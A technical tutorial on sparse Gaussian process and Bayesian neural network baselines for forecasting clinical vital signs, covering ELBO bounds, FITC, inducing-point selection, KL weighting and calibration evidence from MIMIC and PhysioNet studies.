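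The two copies of $p(\mathbf{f}\mid\mathbf{u})$ inside the logarithm cancel, and with them the only term that needs an $N\times N$ inverse. Averaging $\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{f})$ over the curves that agree with $\mathbf{u}$ gives

$$\log\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{y}\mid K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{u},\,\sigma_n^2 I)-\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\operatorname{tr}(K-Q)$$

The best $q(\mathbf{u})$ is then a Gaussian with a known formula, and substituting it leaves

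$$\text{ELBO} = -\tfrac12\mathbf{y}^\top(Q+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}-\tfrac12\log|Q+\sigma_n^2I|-\tfrac N2\log2\pi-\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\operatorname{tr}(K-Q)$$

The first three terms (the fit, the complexity penalty and a constant) are the log marginal likelihood from the previous section with $Q$ in place of $K$. The last term, the trace penalty, is the sum of the leftover variance at all training cases divided by twice the noise variance. Without it, the formula is no longer a lower bound and can greatly overstate how well the model explains the data.

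The forecast at a new input $x_*$ uses the vector $\mathbf{q}_* = K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{u*}$, where $\mathbf{k}_{u*}$ holds the kernel values between the inducing points and $x_*$:

$$\bar f_* = \mathbf{q}_*^\top(Q+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \mathbb{V}[f_*] = k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf{q}_*^\top(Q+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{q}_*$$

These are the exact formulas with $Q$ in place of $K$, except that the first term of the variance is still the full prior variance $k(x_*,x_*)$. Far from every inducing point, the forecast returns to the prior. As with an exact GP, an interval for a new reading must also include the noise variance.

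### What too few inducing points do

The patient from the previous section had a heart rate 4 beats above its mean at hour 1 and 8 above at hour 2. The signal variance is 100, the noise variance 4 and the length-scale one hour. If a single inducing point at hour 1.5 summarises both readings, every entry of $Q$ is 77.9, which leaves 22.1 of the signal variance unexplained at each reading. The trace penalty is 44.2/8, or 5.5, and the ELBO is −11.8, well below the exact log marginal likelihood of −6.6.

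Raising the noise variance shrinks the penalty. With the other hyperparameters fixed, the ELBO is highest at a noise variance of 45.6, a standard deviation of 6.8 beats instead of 2. The readings themselves give no reason for this, because their exact marginal likelihood goes up as the noise variance falls below 4. Titsias shows where the increase comes from. At a maximum of the ELBO, the noise variance satisfies

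$$\sigma_n^2 = \frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{y}-K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\frac1N\operatorname{tr}(K-Q)$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the readings and the curve rebuilt from the inducing points, here 23.5. The second is the average variance the inducing points leave unexplained, here 22.1, which is purely approximation error. The fitted noise variance includes both terms.

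The table gives the mean forecast for a new reading, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Time of forecast | Exact GP | One inducing point, noise variance 4 | One inducing point, noise variance refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2, repeat reading | 7.7 (2.8) | 5.8 (5.3) | 4.6 (9.2) |
| Hour 3 | 4.9 (7.9) | 2.2 (9.7) | 1.7 (11.7) |
| Hour 5 | 0.1 (10.2) | 0.0 (10.2) | 0.0 (12.1) |

The exact GP's widest interval is 3.6 times its narrowest. After refitting, the sparse GP's widest is only 1.3 times its narrowest.

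The trace penalty also favours smoother curves. Increasing the length-scale from one hour to three raises the exact log marginal likelihood by only 0.4 but raises the ELBO by 4.8, because the penalty drops from 5.5 to 0.7. In a window-based forecaster, overly long length-scales give quite different windows similar forecasts, all closer to the overall average. Average coverage may still be near 95%, since the inflated noise variance roughly matches the larger errors, so readers can miss the problem if a results table reports only coverage.

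How much this matters depends on the data. *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, 2025) compared SGPR with exact GPs on three datasets of about 10,000 training cases each, using the average log probability of test readings (higher is better). On Elevators, SGPR with 1,024 inducing points came within 0.001 of the exact GP. On Pol, the exact GP scored 1.089, while SGPR scored 0.821 with 1,024 inducing points and 0.958 with 2,048.

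The same paper proposes a cheap improvement, which replaces the trace penalty with

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\log\!\left(1+\frac{k_{ii}-q_{ii}}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

This is never larger than the trace penalty, so the new bound is at least as tight, and it takes the same amount of computation. In the heart-rate example, the penalty falls from 5.5 to 1.9 and the best noise variance from 45.6 to 30.6. On Pol, the new bound raised the score with 1,024 inducing points to 0.920, which is still lower than the old bound's score with 2,048. *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes* (Bui, Ashman and Turner, 2025) derives another tighter bound that also needs no extra computation, and it matched or beat the standard bound in the paper's experiments. Both bounds are worth using where the software supports them, but they don't make up for having far too few inducing points.

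### FITC and the opposite error

An older sparse method, the fully independent training conditional (FITC), drops the trace penalty and adds the leftover variances to the noise:

$$Q+\operatorname{diag}(K-Q)+\sigma_n^2I$$

Each training case then has its own noise level, low near an inducing point and high far from one. Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016) showed in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* that FITC can therefore explain scatter in the readings without the noise variance, and may estimate that variance as almost zero. They fitted FITC and SGPR, each with eight inducing points, to 100 points from a standard one-dimensional test set. The exact GP estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.274. SGPR almost reproduced the exact predictions, but the best FITC fit estimated almost no noise.

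The FITC objective is also not a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. In the heart-rate example, with the noise variance at 4, it is −6.4, slightly above the exact value of −6.6. Bauer and colleagues started FITC from the exact GP's solution, with an inducing point on every training input. The optimiser moved away from that solution, lowering the negative log marginal likelihood from 33.9 to 28.4, and several inducing points ended up on top of one another. SGPR stayed at the exact solution when started there.

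FITC can still forecast well, and its input-dependent noise may suit vital signs better than the constant noise of a standard GP. On the abalone dataset, it assigned higher probability to the test data than the exact GP did. A researcher can reasonably include FITC as a separate model, but should not describe it as an approximation to a GP. Its noise variance also cannot be used to split a prediction interval into noise and model uncertainty, because FITC can underestimate the noise. An SGPR with too few inducing points overestimates it.

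### A training recipe

Training can fail even with a good objective. Bauer and colleagues fitted SGPR to a robot-arm dataset with 32 inputs and 7,168 training cases, optimising 40 inducing points and the hyperparameters together from random starting values. The test error was 0.979, and the model treated nearly all variation as noise. An exact GP trained on 2,048 of the cases had an error of 0.209. When they started SGPR from FITC's solution instead, its error fell to 0.212. This shows that 40 inducing points were enough and that the optimiser had got stuck in a poor solution in the first run.

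Ober, Artemev and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Baselines and Benchmarking Approximate Gaussian Processes*, avoid that joint optimisation. Their procedure takes the same inputs as an exact GP and leaves no settings to the user:

1. Normalise the data. Set the noise variance to 0.01 and the signal variance and all length-scales to 1.
2. Start with $M = 10$ inducing points and choose them from the training inputs by greedy variance, which repeatedly adds the input with the largest leftover variance.
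3. Keep the inducing points fixed and maximise the ELBO over the hyperparameters with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from its previous steps and needs no learning rate.
4. Choose the inducing points again with the new hyperparameters. If the ELBO has not dropped, return to step 3, for up to 20 rounds.
5. Record the ELBO, an upper bound on the log marginal likelihood and the forecast scores.
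6. Raise $M$ to 20, 50, 100 and so on up to 10,000, restarting from the original hyperparameters each time. Stop once $M$ would exceed 80% of the training cases, because an exact GP is then just as practical.

Restarting in step 6 matters because hyperparameters fitted with few inducing points tend to make the model too smooth, and the optimiser could stay near them. Greedy variance selection also suits overlapping clinical windows, because once it picks a window, that window's near-copies have almost no leftover variance and it picks something different next. A random sample would contain many near-copies.

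When inducing points lie close together, $K_{uu}$ is almost singular, and its factorisation can fail and stop the run. The usual remedy is jitter, a small number added to the diagonal of $K_{uu}$. Too much jitter lowers the ELBO, so Ober and colleagues start at $10^{-10}$ and multiply by ten after each failed attempt, for up to ten attempts. Titsias shows that the ELBO with jitter is still a valid lower bound, because adding jitter is equivalent to summarising the data with slightly noisy values of the curve.

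L-BFGS sometimes tries extreme hyperparameters that cause an error. When this happens, Ober and colleagues clear its history and restart it from where it was. They also set the trace to zero when rounding errors make it slightly negative. With these changes, they no longer need to set upper limits on the hyperparameters by hand for each dataset.

### Checking that the fit is nearly exact

It is tempting to stop raising $M$ when the ELBO stops improving. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, warn that one more point may add little while several more, well placed, would add a lot. Three of the 12 datasets in Ober and colleagues' tests show how differently the ELBO can behave:

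| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs | ELBO, M = 100 | M = 200 | M = 500 | M = 1,000 | M = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skillcraft | 2,837 | 19 | −4,025 | −4,025 | −2,798 | −2,797 | more than the data |
| Keggundirected | 54,066 | 27 | 35,926 | 36,454 | 37,084 | 37,477 | 37,695 |
| Kin40k | 34,000 | 8 | −30,004 | −22,153 | −11,361 | −2,587 | 19,378 |

On Skillcraft, the ELBO changed by about one between 10 and 200 inducing points, and over that range the forecasts were no better than always predicting the average. Anyone who stopped at 200 would have reported this baseline as converged. Kin40k has fewer training cases and inputs than Keggundirected, yet 5,000 inducing points were not enough for it.

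A safer test compares the ELBO with an upper bound that costs about the same to compute. With $t=\operatorname{tr}(K-Q)$, it is

$$-\tfrac12\mathbf{y}^\top(Q+tI+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}-\tfrac12\log|Q+\sigma_n^2I|-\tfrac N2\log2\pi$$

The exact log marginal likelihood lies between the two bounds, so the gap between them is at least as large as the KL divergence. In the heart-rate example, the bounds are −11.8 and −5.3, a gap far too wide to trust the fit. Burt and colleagues also show that a small gap guarantees forecasts close to the exact ones. With a gap of 0.005, every mean forecast is within 0.1 standard deviations of the exact one, and every variance of the curve is within about 17% of its exact value.

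Ober and colleagues demonstrate the check on the full 200-point version of the one-dimensional test set. The ELBO had converged by 12 inducing points, and the upper bound met it at slightly more than 16. Comparison with an exact GP confirmed that SGPR had not settled on worse hyperparameters. The bounds alone cannot rule this out because both are computed with whatever hyperparameters the optimiser found.

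Their second example is a step function. They used a Matérn 1/2 kernel, which is rougher than the Matérn kernels in the previous section and had the highest exact marginal likelihood of the standard kernels that depend only on distance. The bounds never met, even with almost as many inducing points as data points. The fitted length-scale kept shrinking as $M$ grew because of the jump, and with a short length-scale each inducing point describes only the function near it. With the arc-cosine kernel, which suits jumps, four inducing points were enough. When time is the input, a blood pressure that jumps after a change in drug dose could cause the same problem, and a better kernel may help more than additional inducing points.

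The check is hard to pass in full on large datasets. Ober and colleagues call five of the 12 fits near-exact, including the one on Keggundirected, mainly because the ELBO levelled off. On Keggundirected, the upper bound had not fully converged in every run, and the ELBO still rose by 32 between 2,000 and 5,000 points. This fit is probably close enough for a forecasting baseline, but it is far from the gap of 0.005 that would guarantee close agreement.

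Clinical windows still need the check because theoretical bounds are too loose to set the number of inducing points. Burt and colleagues prove that, for a squared exponential kernel with $D$ inputs, a number proportional to $(\log N)^D$ is enough. For the 25 inputs of a PhysioNet 2012 window, $(\log N)^D$ exceeds the number of training cases by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Far fewer should be enough in practice, because successive readings of a vital sign are similar and the windows fill only a small part of the 25-dimensional space. Burt and colleagues note that clustered inputs and smooth kernels both reduce the number needed. Rough Matérn kernels increase it, and the bounds for these kernels give no useful limit with 25 inputs.

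An exact GP is better when it is feasible. Ober and colleagues found it generally faster than either approximation they tested, and they ran it on a dataset with 14,772 training cases. PhysioNet 2012 has 11,608, so a researcher with a similar GPU could fit an exact GP there and use the MIMIC data to show what is lost by using a sparse GP.

### When to train on minibatches

SGPR uses all the training data at every step. Stochastic variational GP regression (SVGP) keeps the mean and covariance of $q(\mathbf{u})$ as parameters to be learned, instead of solving for them. The ELBO then becomes a sum over training cases minus a KL term:

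$$\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid f(x_i))\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\mathbf{u})\,\Vert\,p(\mathbf{u})\big]$$

A random batch of cases gives an unbiased estimate of the sum, so the computation per step no longer depends on $N$. SVGP is the right choice for millions of windows or for non-Gaussian outcomes, such as whether a patient's blood pressure will fall below 65 mmHg. Neither applies to the MIMIC data, where the main matrix takes only about 1.6 GB even with 5,000 inducing points.

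Ober and colleagues consider SVGP a worse baseline than SGPR because it has many more parameters and settings. With 1,000 inducing points, $q(\mathbf{u})$ alone adds about 500,000 parameters. The random batches also make the optimisation noisy and rule out standard L-BFGS, so the user has to choose a batch size, a learning rate and its decay schedule, and momentum settings. They searched over these on Keggundirected, training for 20,000 steps each time. No combination was as fast as SGPR, and the best one barely improved on SGPR's ELBO, even though SVGP could also move its inducing points. They expect the best settings to differ between datasets. If SVGP is unavoidable, they advise using the largest feasible batches, training for much longer than usual and lowering the learning rate gradually.

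### Reporting the comparison

Researchers often fix $M$, train once and report a single row of test scores. Ober and colleagues recommend reporting more than that when comparing GP approximations, and most of their advice also applies to a sparse GP that serves as a baseline for other kinds of model:

- Measure how close the approximation is to the exact GP where possible, since a good test score does not establish this. FITC can beat the exact GP on test data and still be a poor approximation to it.
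- Give every method an automatic rule for its settings, and count the cost of any tuning as part of the method.
- Show performance over a range of computing budgets, and also how much computing each method needs to reach a given level of performance.
- Across several datasets, count how often each approximation becomes near-exact and how much computing that takes.

The baselines also include linear regression and a constant forecast. On the Tamielectric dataset, SGPR's ELBO was about the same at nearly every $M$, and linear regression explained the data equally well, so comparing methods on it would reveal little about GPs. For vital signs, the last observed value should also be a baseline.

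If two near-exact approximations give different forecasts, the hyperparameters are the likely cause. Copying them from one method to the other will confirm this. The same test is useful when a published GP baseline scores much worse than a new fit on the same data.

### Deep kernels and computation-aware GPs

A deep-kernel GP uses a neural network to turn each input window into a short list of features, which the kernel then compares. Training adjusts the network and the GP together. *Uncertainty-Aware Time-to-Event Prediction using Deep Kernel Accelerated Failure Time Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies this design to health records. A recurrent network summarises each patient's history, and a sparse GP forecasts the logarithm of the time until an event. On two datasets, the model was more accurate than recurrent networks alone, and its errors were smaller where its variance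 was lower.

A deep-kernel GP is a stronger forecaster than a plain GP for long, irregular records, but its uncertainty is harder to trust. The GP treats the network's features as exact, so its variance omits uncertainty about the network. Li, Rao and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Deep Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Uncertainty Estimation in Electronic Health Records* and also put distributions on some of the network's weights. The weights also act as thousands of extra kernel hyperparameters, which weakens the marginal likelihood's protection against overfitting. A deep-kernel GP is therefore better as an additional baseline than as a replacement for SGPR.

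In *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) compress the readings into a limited number of weighted sums and compute the GP posterior as if those sums were the only data, so whatever the sums leave out remains as extra variance. With fixed hyperparameters, the variance is never smaller than the exact GP's and shrinks towards the exact value as the number of sums grows. SVGP has no such guarantee. In one of their examples, SVGP's variance was almost zero at an inducing point far from any data.

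Wenger and colleagues also derive a training objective whose computation grows linearly with the number of cases, and they trained on 1.8 million cases within a few hours on one GPU. Their method can outperform SGPR and SVGP on medium to large datasets, and in a small example it attributed less of the variation to noise than SVGP did. It is therefore a good candidate where SGPR's bounds remain far apart. However, its guarantee is only relative to an exact GP, which can be overconfident about a new patient.

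## Building a Bayesian neural network baseline

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) represents uncertainty through its weights, whereas a GP does so through a kernel. A BNN handles large training sets and multiple signals more easily than a GP, and its noise level can differ between patients. However, the exact posterior of a realistic network is intractable, so BNNs have no counterpart to the pair of bounds that shows when a sparse GP is close to the exact one. If a BNN baseline performs badly, the cause may be the model, the approximation or a single badly chosen setting.

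### The posterior over weights

A small network for the PhysioNet 2012 task might have 25 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 30 outputs. The outputs are a mean and a noise standard deviation for each of the 15 future values (five signals at three horizons). This network has 7,774 weights, including biases.

Ordinary training finds one value for each weight. A BNN starts instead with a prior $p(\mathbf{w})$, usually an independent bell curve around zero for each weight, and updates it with the training data $D$ by Bayes's rule:

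$$p(\mathbf{w}\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\mathbf{w})\,p(\mathbf{w})}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid\mathbf{w})\,p(\mathbf{w})\,d\mathbf{w}$$

The likelihood $p(D\mid\mathbf{w})$ is high for weights whose forecasts match the recorded values. The marginal likelihood $p(D)$, which averages the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights, is harder to compute. In GP regression this average has a formula, because the readings are the curve's values plus Gaussian noise. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so the average has no formula. Computing it by brute force is also infeasible, since trying just two values for each of the 7,774 weights would take about $10^{2340}$ runs of the network.

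### Bayes by Backprop

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, the most common approximation. The method replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\mathbf{w})$ and adjusts $q$ to be as close to the posterior as its form allows. Usually $q$ is a mean-field Gaussian, in which the weights are independent and each weight $w_j$ has its own mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. This doubles the number of learned parameters in the example network from 7,774 to 15,548.

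As in SGPR, training maximises the evidence lower bound:

$$\text{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\mathbf{w})\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\mathbf{w})\,\Vert\,p(\mathbf{w})\big]$$

The first term rewards weights that forecast the training data well, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The first term is an average over random weights, which is a problem for gradient-based training because a random draw has no derivative with respect to $m_j$ and $s_j$. Bayes by Backprop gets around this by drawing a standard Gaussian number $\varepsilon_j$ and computing the weight from it:

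$$w_j=m_j+s_j\,\varepsilon_j,\qquad s_j=\log(1+e^{\rho_j})$$

The second formula keeps $s_j$ positive whatever value the optimiser gives $\rho_j$. Since $\varepsilon_j$ does not depend on the parameters, backpropagation treats it as a constant. The gradient for $m_j$ is the ordinary gradient for the weight, and the gradient for $s_j$ is that gradient multiplied by $\varepsilon_j$. Each training step draws a fresh set of $\varepsilon_j$, runs a batch of cases through the resulting network and updates the means and standard deviations.

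With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $s_p$ centred on zero, the KL term has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_j\left[\log\frac{s_p}{s_j}+\frac{s_j^2+m_j^2}{2s_p^2}-\frac12\right]$$

If $s_p=1$, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 adds a penalty of 1.93 units of log-likelihood, while a weight that stays at the prior adds none. Other priors may require sampling to estimate this term too. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) uses a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, for which the term has no closed form.

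### From weight samples to an interval

To make a forecast, the trained BNN draws $S$ sets of weights and runs the patient's input window through each. Draw $s$ gives a mean $\mu_s$ and a noise standard deviation $\sigma_s$. The forecast $\hat\mu$ is the average of the means, and its variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}=\underbrace{\frac1S\sum_s\sigma_s^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1S\sum_s(\mu_s-\hat\mu)^2}_{\text{model}}$$

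Suppose five draws give heart rate forecasts of 82, 85, 84, 80 and 84 beats per minute, with noise standard deviations of 4, 5, 4, 5 and 5. The mean forecast is 83, the noise variance is 21.4 and the model variance is 3.2. The total standard deviation is 5.0, and the 95% interval runs from 73 to 93.

Some BNN implementations return only a mean for each draw, so the interval reflects only the spread of those means and omits the noise variance, a mistake that can also be made with a GP interval. Here the interval would run from 79.5 to 86.5 and contain about 52% of readings if the full distribution is correct.

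In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) first tested networks without a noise output on seven forecasting datasets, mostly industrial and environmental signals. Nominal 90% intervals covered 81% of values for a BNN with low-rank weight matrices, 33% for Monte Carlo dropout and 25% for an ensemble of five networks. When they added a noise output and changed the training loss to match, coverage rose to 90%, 88% and 85%. An ordinary network with a noise output and fixed weights reached 83%, so modelling the noise gave most of the nominal coverage without a distribution over weights. Their standard mean-field BNN, which they report only with the noise output, covered 92% and had the widest intervals.

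A noise output can also slow the learning of the mean. Under the Gaussian log-likelihood, the gradient for the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. If the network assigns a large $\sigma$ to a volatile patient early in training, that patient has little influence on the mean, and the resulting poor forecast makes the large $\sigma$ look justified. Toure and colleagues weaken this effect by multiplying each case's loss by $\sigma$, held constant during differentiation, which changes the gradient to $(\mu-y)/\sigma$.

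### Settings that can spoil the baseline

Most BNN failures leave a recognisable trace in the training run or in the forecasts on validation data.

| Setting | Sign that it is too small | Sign that it is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Prior width | Forecasts stay near the average, and training error is well above an ordinary network's | Networks drawn from the prior forecast impossible values |
| Weight on the KL term | Draws barely differ, and the BNN behaves like an ordinary network | Every patient gets nearly the same forecast, and most weights match the prior |
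| Initial weight standard deviation | The standard deviations hardly change during training | Training loss stays at the level of a constant forecast |
| Noise output | Coverage is far below the stated level | Intervals are wide and mean forecasts flat for volatile patients |
| Number of samples | Repeating a forecast changes its interval noticeably | Only computing time suffers |

A prior with standard deviation 1 for every weight is very wide for a network. With standardised inputs, the example network's forecasts under this prior have a standard deviation about 163 times that of the data, or over 2,000 beats per minute for a heart rate with a standard deviation of 15. Dividing the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, while leaving the biases alone, reduces the factor to 1.4. The prior can also be centred on values other than zero. In *Evidence-Guided Neural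 Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting*, Islam, Deighan and colleagues (2026) train on a group of patients and use the resulting posterior as the prior for a new one. This is an attractive way to personalise a vital-sign forecaster with a few days of data.

Errors in the weight on the KL term usually come from scaling. The ELBO sums the log-likelihood over all training cases, but most software averages the loss over a batch, so with 11,608 training cases the KL term must be divided by 11,608. If the loss also averages over the 15 outputs, the KL term is still 15 times too large. If the loss instead sums over a batch of 128, the right divisor is the number of batches, 91, and dividing by the number of cases makes the term 128 times too small. Toure and Stephens recommend starting with the number of cases or the number of batches as the divisor,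 depending on the implementation, then adjusting the weight on validation data. They also raise the weight gradually during training for stability. In Toure and colleagues' low-rank networks, the final weights ranged from 0.0000005 to 0.03, so copying a value from another paper is unsafe.

Overlapping windows are a reason to set the KL weight above its nominal value. As with a window-based GP, treating the windows as independent makes the posterior too narrow. For the MIMIC data, dividing the log-likelihood by five, the number of readings in a window, would partly correct this. It gives the same optimum as multiplying the KL term by five.

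The initial standard deviation has to be small because noise adds up across a layer. If 64 inputs of size 1 each pass through a weight with standard deviation 0.1, the unit receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, which can obscure the signal. Starting at $\rho=-5$ gives a weight standard deviation of 0.0067 and noise of 0.05. The risk is then that training stops before $\rho$ has moved far enough. The Adam optimiser moves a parameter by roughly its learning rate at each step, so at a rate of 0.001 it needs about 3,000 steps, or 33 passes through the PhysioNet 2012 data, to take $\rho$ from −5 to −2. After ten passes, the reported model uncertainty would mostly reflect the starting value. Comparing histograms of the $s_j$ before and after training shows whether they have moved.

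### How many samples to draw

The standard deviation estimated from $S$ Gaussian draws has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(S-1)}$, which is 35% for 5 draws, 24% for 10 and 7% for 100. In the heart-rate example, overestimating the model standard deviation by 24% would raise the total from 5.0 to only 5.1, because noise dominates. The error matters more if a researcher ranks patients by model uncertainty, since the ranking would be partly due to chance.

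Ten draws are also too few to read an interval directly off the samples. Even if each draw includes noise, a new reading falls between the smallest and largest of ten draws only 82% of the time (9 in 11). Computing the interval from the mean and total variance, or from the mixture of the ten bell curves, avoids this limit.

Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, let the number of draws vary with the input. After each draw they update a range for each class's average probability, using a method that keeps its error guarantee however often they check. Sampling stops once the lower limit for the leading class exceeds the upper limit for every other class. On 1,000 images from a 100-class dataset, the rule used 48.6 draws on average and agreed with a 1,000-draw reference 99.8% of the time. Using the same number of draws for every image required 136 per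 image to reach the same agreement. The adaptive rule was 2.2 times faster, including the time spent on checks. About 10% of images reached the limit of 200 draws without a decision.

This is a classification result, but the method might also work for alarms. Each draw from a forecasting BNN gives a probability that systolic pressure will be 90 mmHg or less, and the same kind of range could be used to decide whether the average probability exceeds 20%. It would only guarantee that more draws from the approximate posterior would not change the answer, which would still be poor if the approximation is poor.

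### Where the mean-field approximation fails

One failure is that weights fall back to the prior. Suppose a researcher widens the example network from 64 to 128 units per layer, which adds 15,936 weights. If each new weight adds a penalty of 1.93 units of log-likelihood, the total penalty is 2.7 per training case, or 0.18 for each of the 15 forecast values. Forecast errors would have to shrink by about 16% to offset it, and extra width rarely helps that much. The optimiser reaches a better objective by leaving the weights entering a new unit at the prior and holding the weights leaving it near zero, which switches the unit off. A large BNN can therefore forecast like a much smaller network, or worse if it switches off too many units. In Toure and colleagues' comparison, the mean-field BNN had the highest squared error of the five methods, 0.443 against 0.406 for the ordinary network. Underfitting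 would explain this, but they did not test for it.

The other failure is too little uncertainty away from the training data, which a model with two weights can show. Let the forecast be $a+bx$, where $x$ is the patient's current heart rate in standard deviations from the average. Both weights have a standard Gaussian prior, the noise variance is 1, and all ten training patients have $x=2$. The data constrain the sum $a+2b$ tightly but $a$ and $b$ individually only weakly, so the exact posterior has a strong negative correlation between them. The standard deviation of the fitted line is 0.31 at $x=2$ and 1.80 at $x=-2$. The best mean-field approximation drops the correlation, and its standard deviation is 0.43 at both points, even though the training data include no patients with slow heart rates.

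Uncertainty can also be too low between clusters of data. Foong and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for some arrangements of clusters, a mean-field network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) cannot be confident at both clusters and very uncertain between them. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) show a related effect in training in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*. They fitted a network to small clusters of points that alternated between high and low, then removed some clusters and continued training. The network's predictions soon became straight lines across the gaps. If every draw or every network bridges a gap with the same straight line, the forecasts agree even though there is no data there. A patient whose individual readings are all common but whose combination of readings is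 new might fall in such a gap.

### Laplace and sampling methods

The Laplace approximation begins with an ordinary trained network. It places a Gaussian at the fitted weights $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ and sets its covariance from the curvature of the loss there:

$$q(\mathbf{w})=\mathcal{N}\big(\hat{\mathbf{w}},\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)$$

The matrix $G$ approximates the curvature of the negative log-likelihood, and $\lambda$ is the inverse of the prior variance. The approximation is exact in the two-weight example, so it recovers the standard deviation of 1.80 at $x=-2$. A full matrix for 7,774 weights has 60 million entries, which is manageable, but larger networks need a shortcut. Keeping only the diagonal of $G$ gives a standard deviation of 0.43 in the two-weight example, the same as the mean-field answer. A better shortcut for a baseline is to use the full matrix for the last layer only and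 keep the other weights fixed.

Sampling methods avoid choosing a form for the posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to each training step:

$$\mathbf{w}\leftarrow\mathbf{w}+\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla\log\big[p(D\mid\mathbf{w})\,p(\mathbf{w})\big]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\boldsymbol\varepsilon$$

With a small step size $\eta$ and enough steps, the weights the sampler visits are approximately draws from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes longer moves and accepts or rejects each one, which removes the error due to step size, but it needs the gradient over all the training data. Computing that gradient is practical for a network of a few thousand weights and some 12,000 cases. A researcher can then use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to check whether a mean-field baseline performs poorly because of the model or because of the approximation.

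The empirical case for these methods is weaker than the theoretical one. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) compared them with mean-field inference on four image-classification datasets, using two large pretrained networks. The Laplace approximation gave the test labels lower probability than mean-field inference did in all eight comparisons, and SGLD gave them higher probability in three of them. Pretrained networks with tens or hundreds of millions of weights are a hard setting for both methods, so the result is weak evidence about small clinical forecasters, but it shows that a Laplace or SGLD baseline needs as much tuning as a mean-field one.

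Toure and Stephens report a more favourable result for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian, including some of the correlations, to the weights an optimiser passes through during training. They forecast air pollution in Beijing from 24-hour windows. SWAG and the mean-field BNN had the same average error, 10.5, but SWAG's intervals covered 97% of readings and the BNN's covered 79%. Part of the extra coverage came from overly wide intervals, as SWAG's average half-width was 2.5 times its root mean squared error.

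### Evidence from clinical data

Of the four clinical studies of mean-field BNNs described here, three use them to predict death, which is a classification task, and one uses them to forecast a blood glucose series.

Lindenmeyer and colleagues predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of 21,139 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. Their network was a transformer, which weighs all the past measurements against one another, with two Bayesian layers before the output. It ranked patients about as well as the best published model on the same benchmark, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.862 against 0.870. After recalibration, its probabilities closely matched the observed death rates. When they discarded the half of patients on whom the draws disagreed most, the area rose by 0.037. But disagreement was highest for patients with intermediate predicted risk, who are hard to classify anyway.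 When they compared only patients with similar predicted risk, the gain fell to 0.002, about what discarding patients at random would give.

They conclude that the BNN critically underestimates model uncertainty. The experiment on patients supports only the narrower claim that the BNN's model uncertainty did not identify its errors. All the patients came from one hospital, and thousands of them were in the training set, so true model uncertainty may have been small for most. The argument that the BNN also underestimates it for unusual patients depends on the experiment with clusters.

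*Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compared how faithfully three methods reproduce the posterior when predicting death from prostate cancer, using data from a large US screening trial. All three had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 and well-calibrated probabilities, but the mean-field BNN and an ensemble gave systematically biased estimates of model uncertainty. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), whose uncertainty is designed to grow with distance from the training data, did better. Good calibration on patients similar to those in the training data is therefore no evidence that a BNN's model uncertainty is right.

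Toure and Stephens also predicted death in MIMIC-III, using 44 features of each stay, with 40,406 stays for training and 4,490 for testing. Their mean-field BNN assigned lower probability to the true outcomes than the same network with ordinary training, and its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.895 against 0.922. When they added records of newborns, the BNN's uncertainty separated newborns from adults with an AUROC of 0.770, which is modest given how much normal heart rate and blood pressure differ between the two groups.

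Their own version, the singular BNN, represents each weight matrix as the product of two thin random matrices. Weights that share a row or column of these matrices vary together, which restores some of the correlation that the mean-field form drops. The singular BNN used 70% fewer parameters than the mean-field BNN and separated newborns slightly better, at 0.802, but the difference is within the variation between runs (0.051 for the mean-field BNN). It was no better at predicting death.

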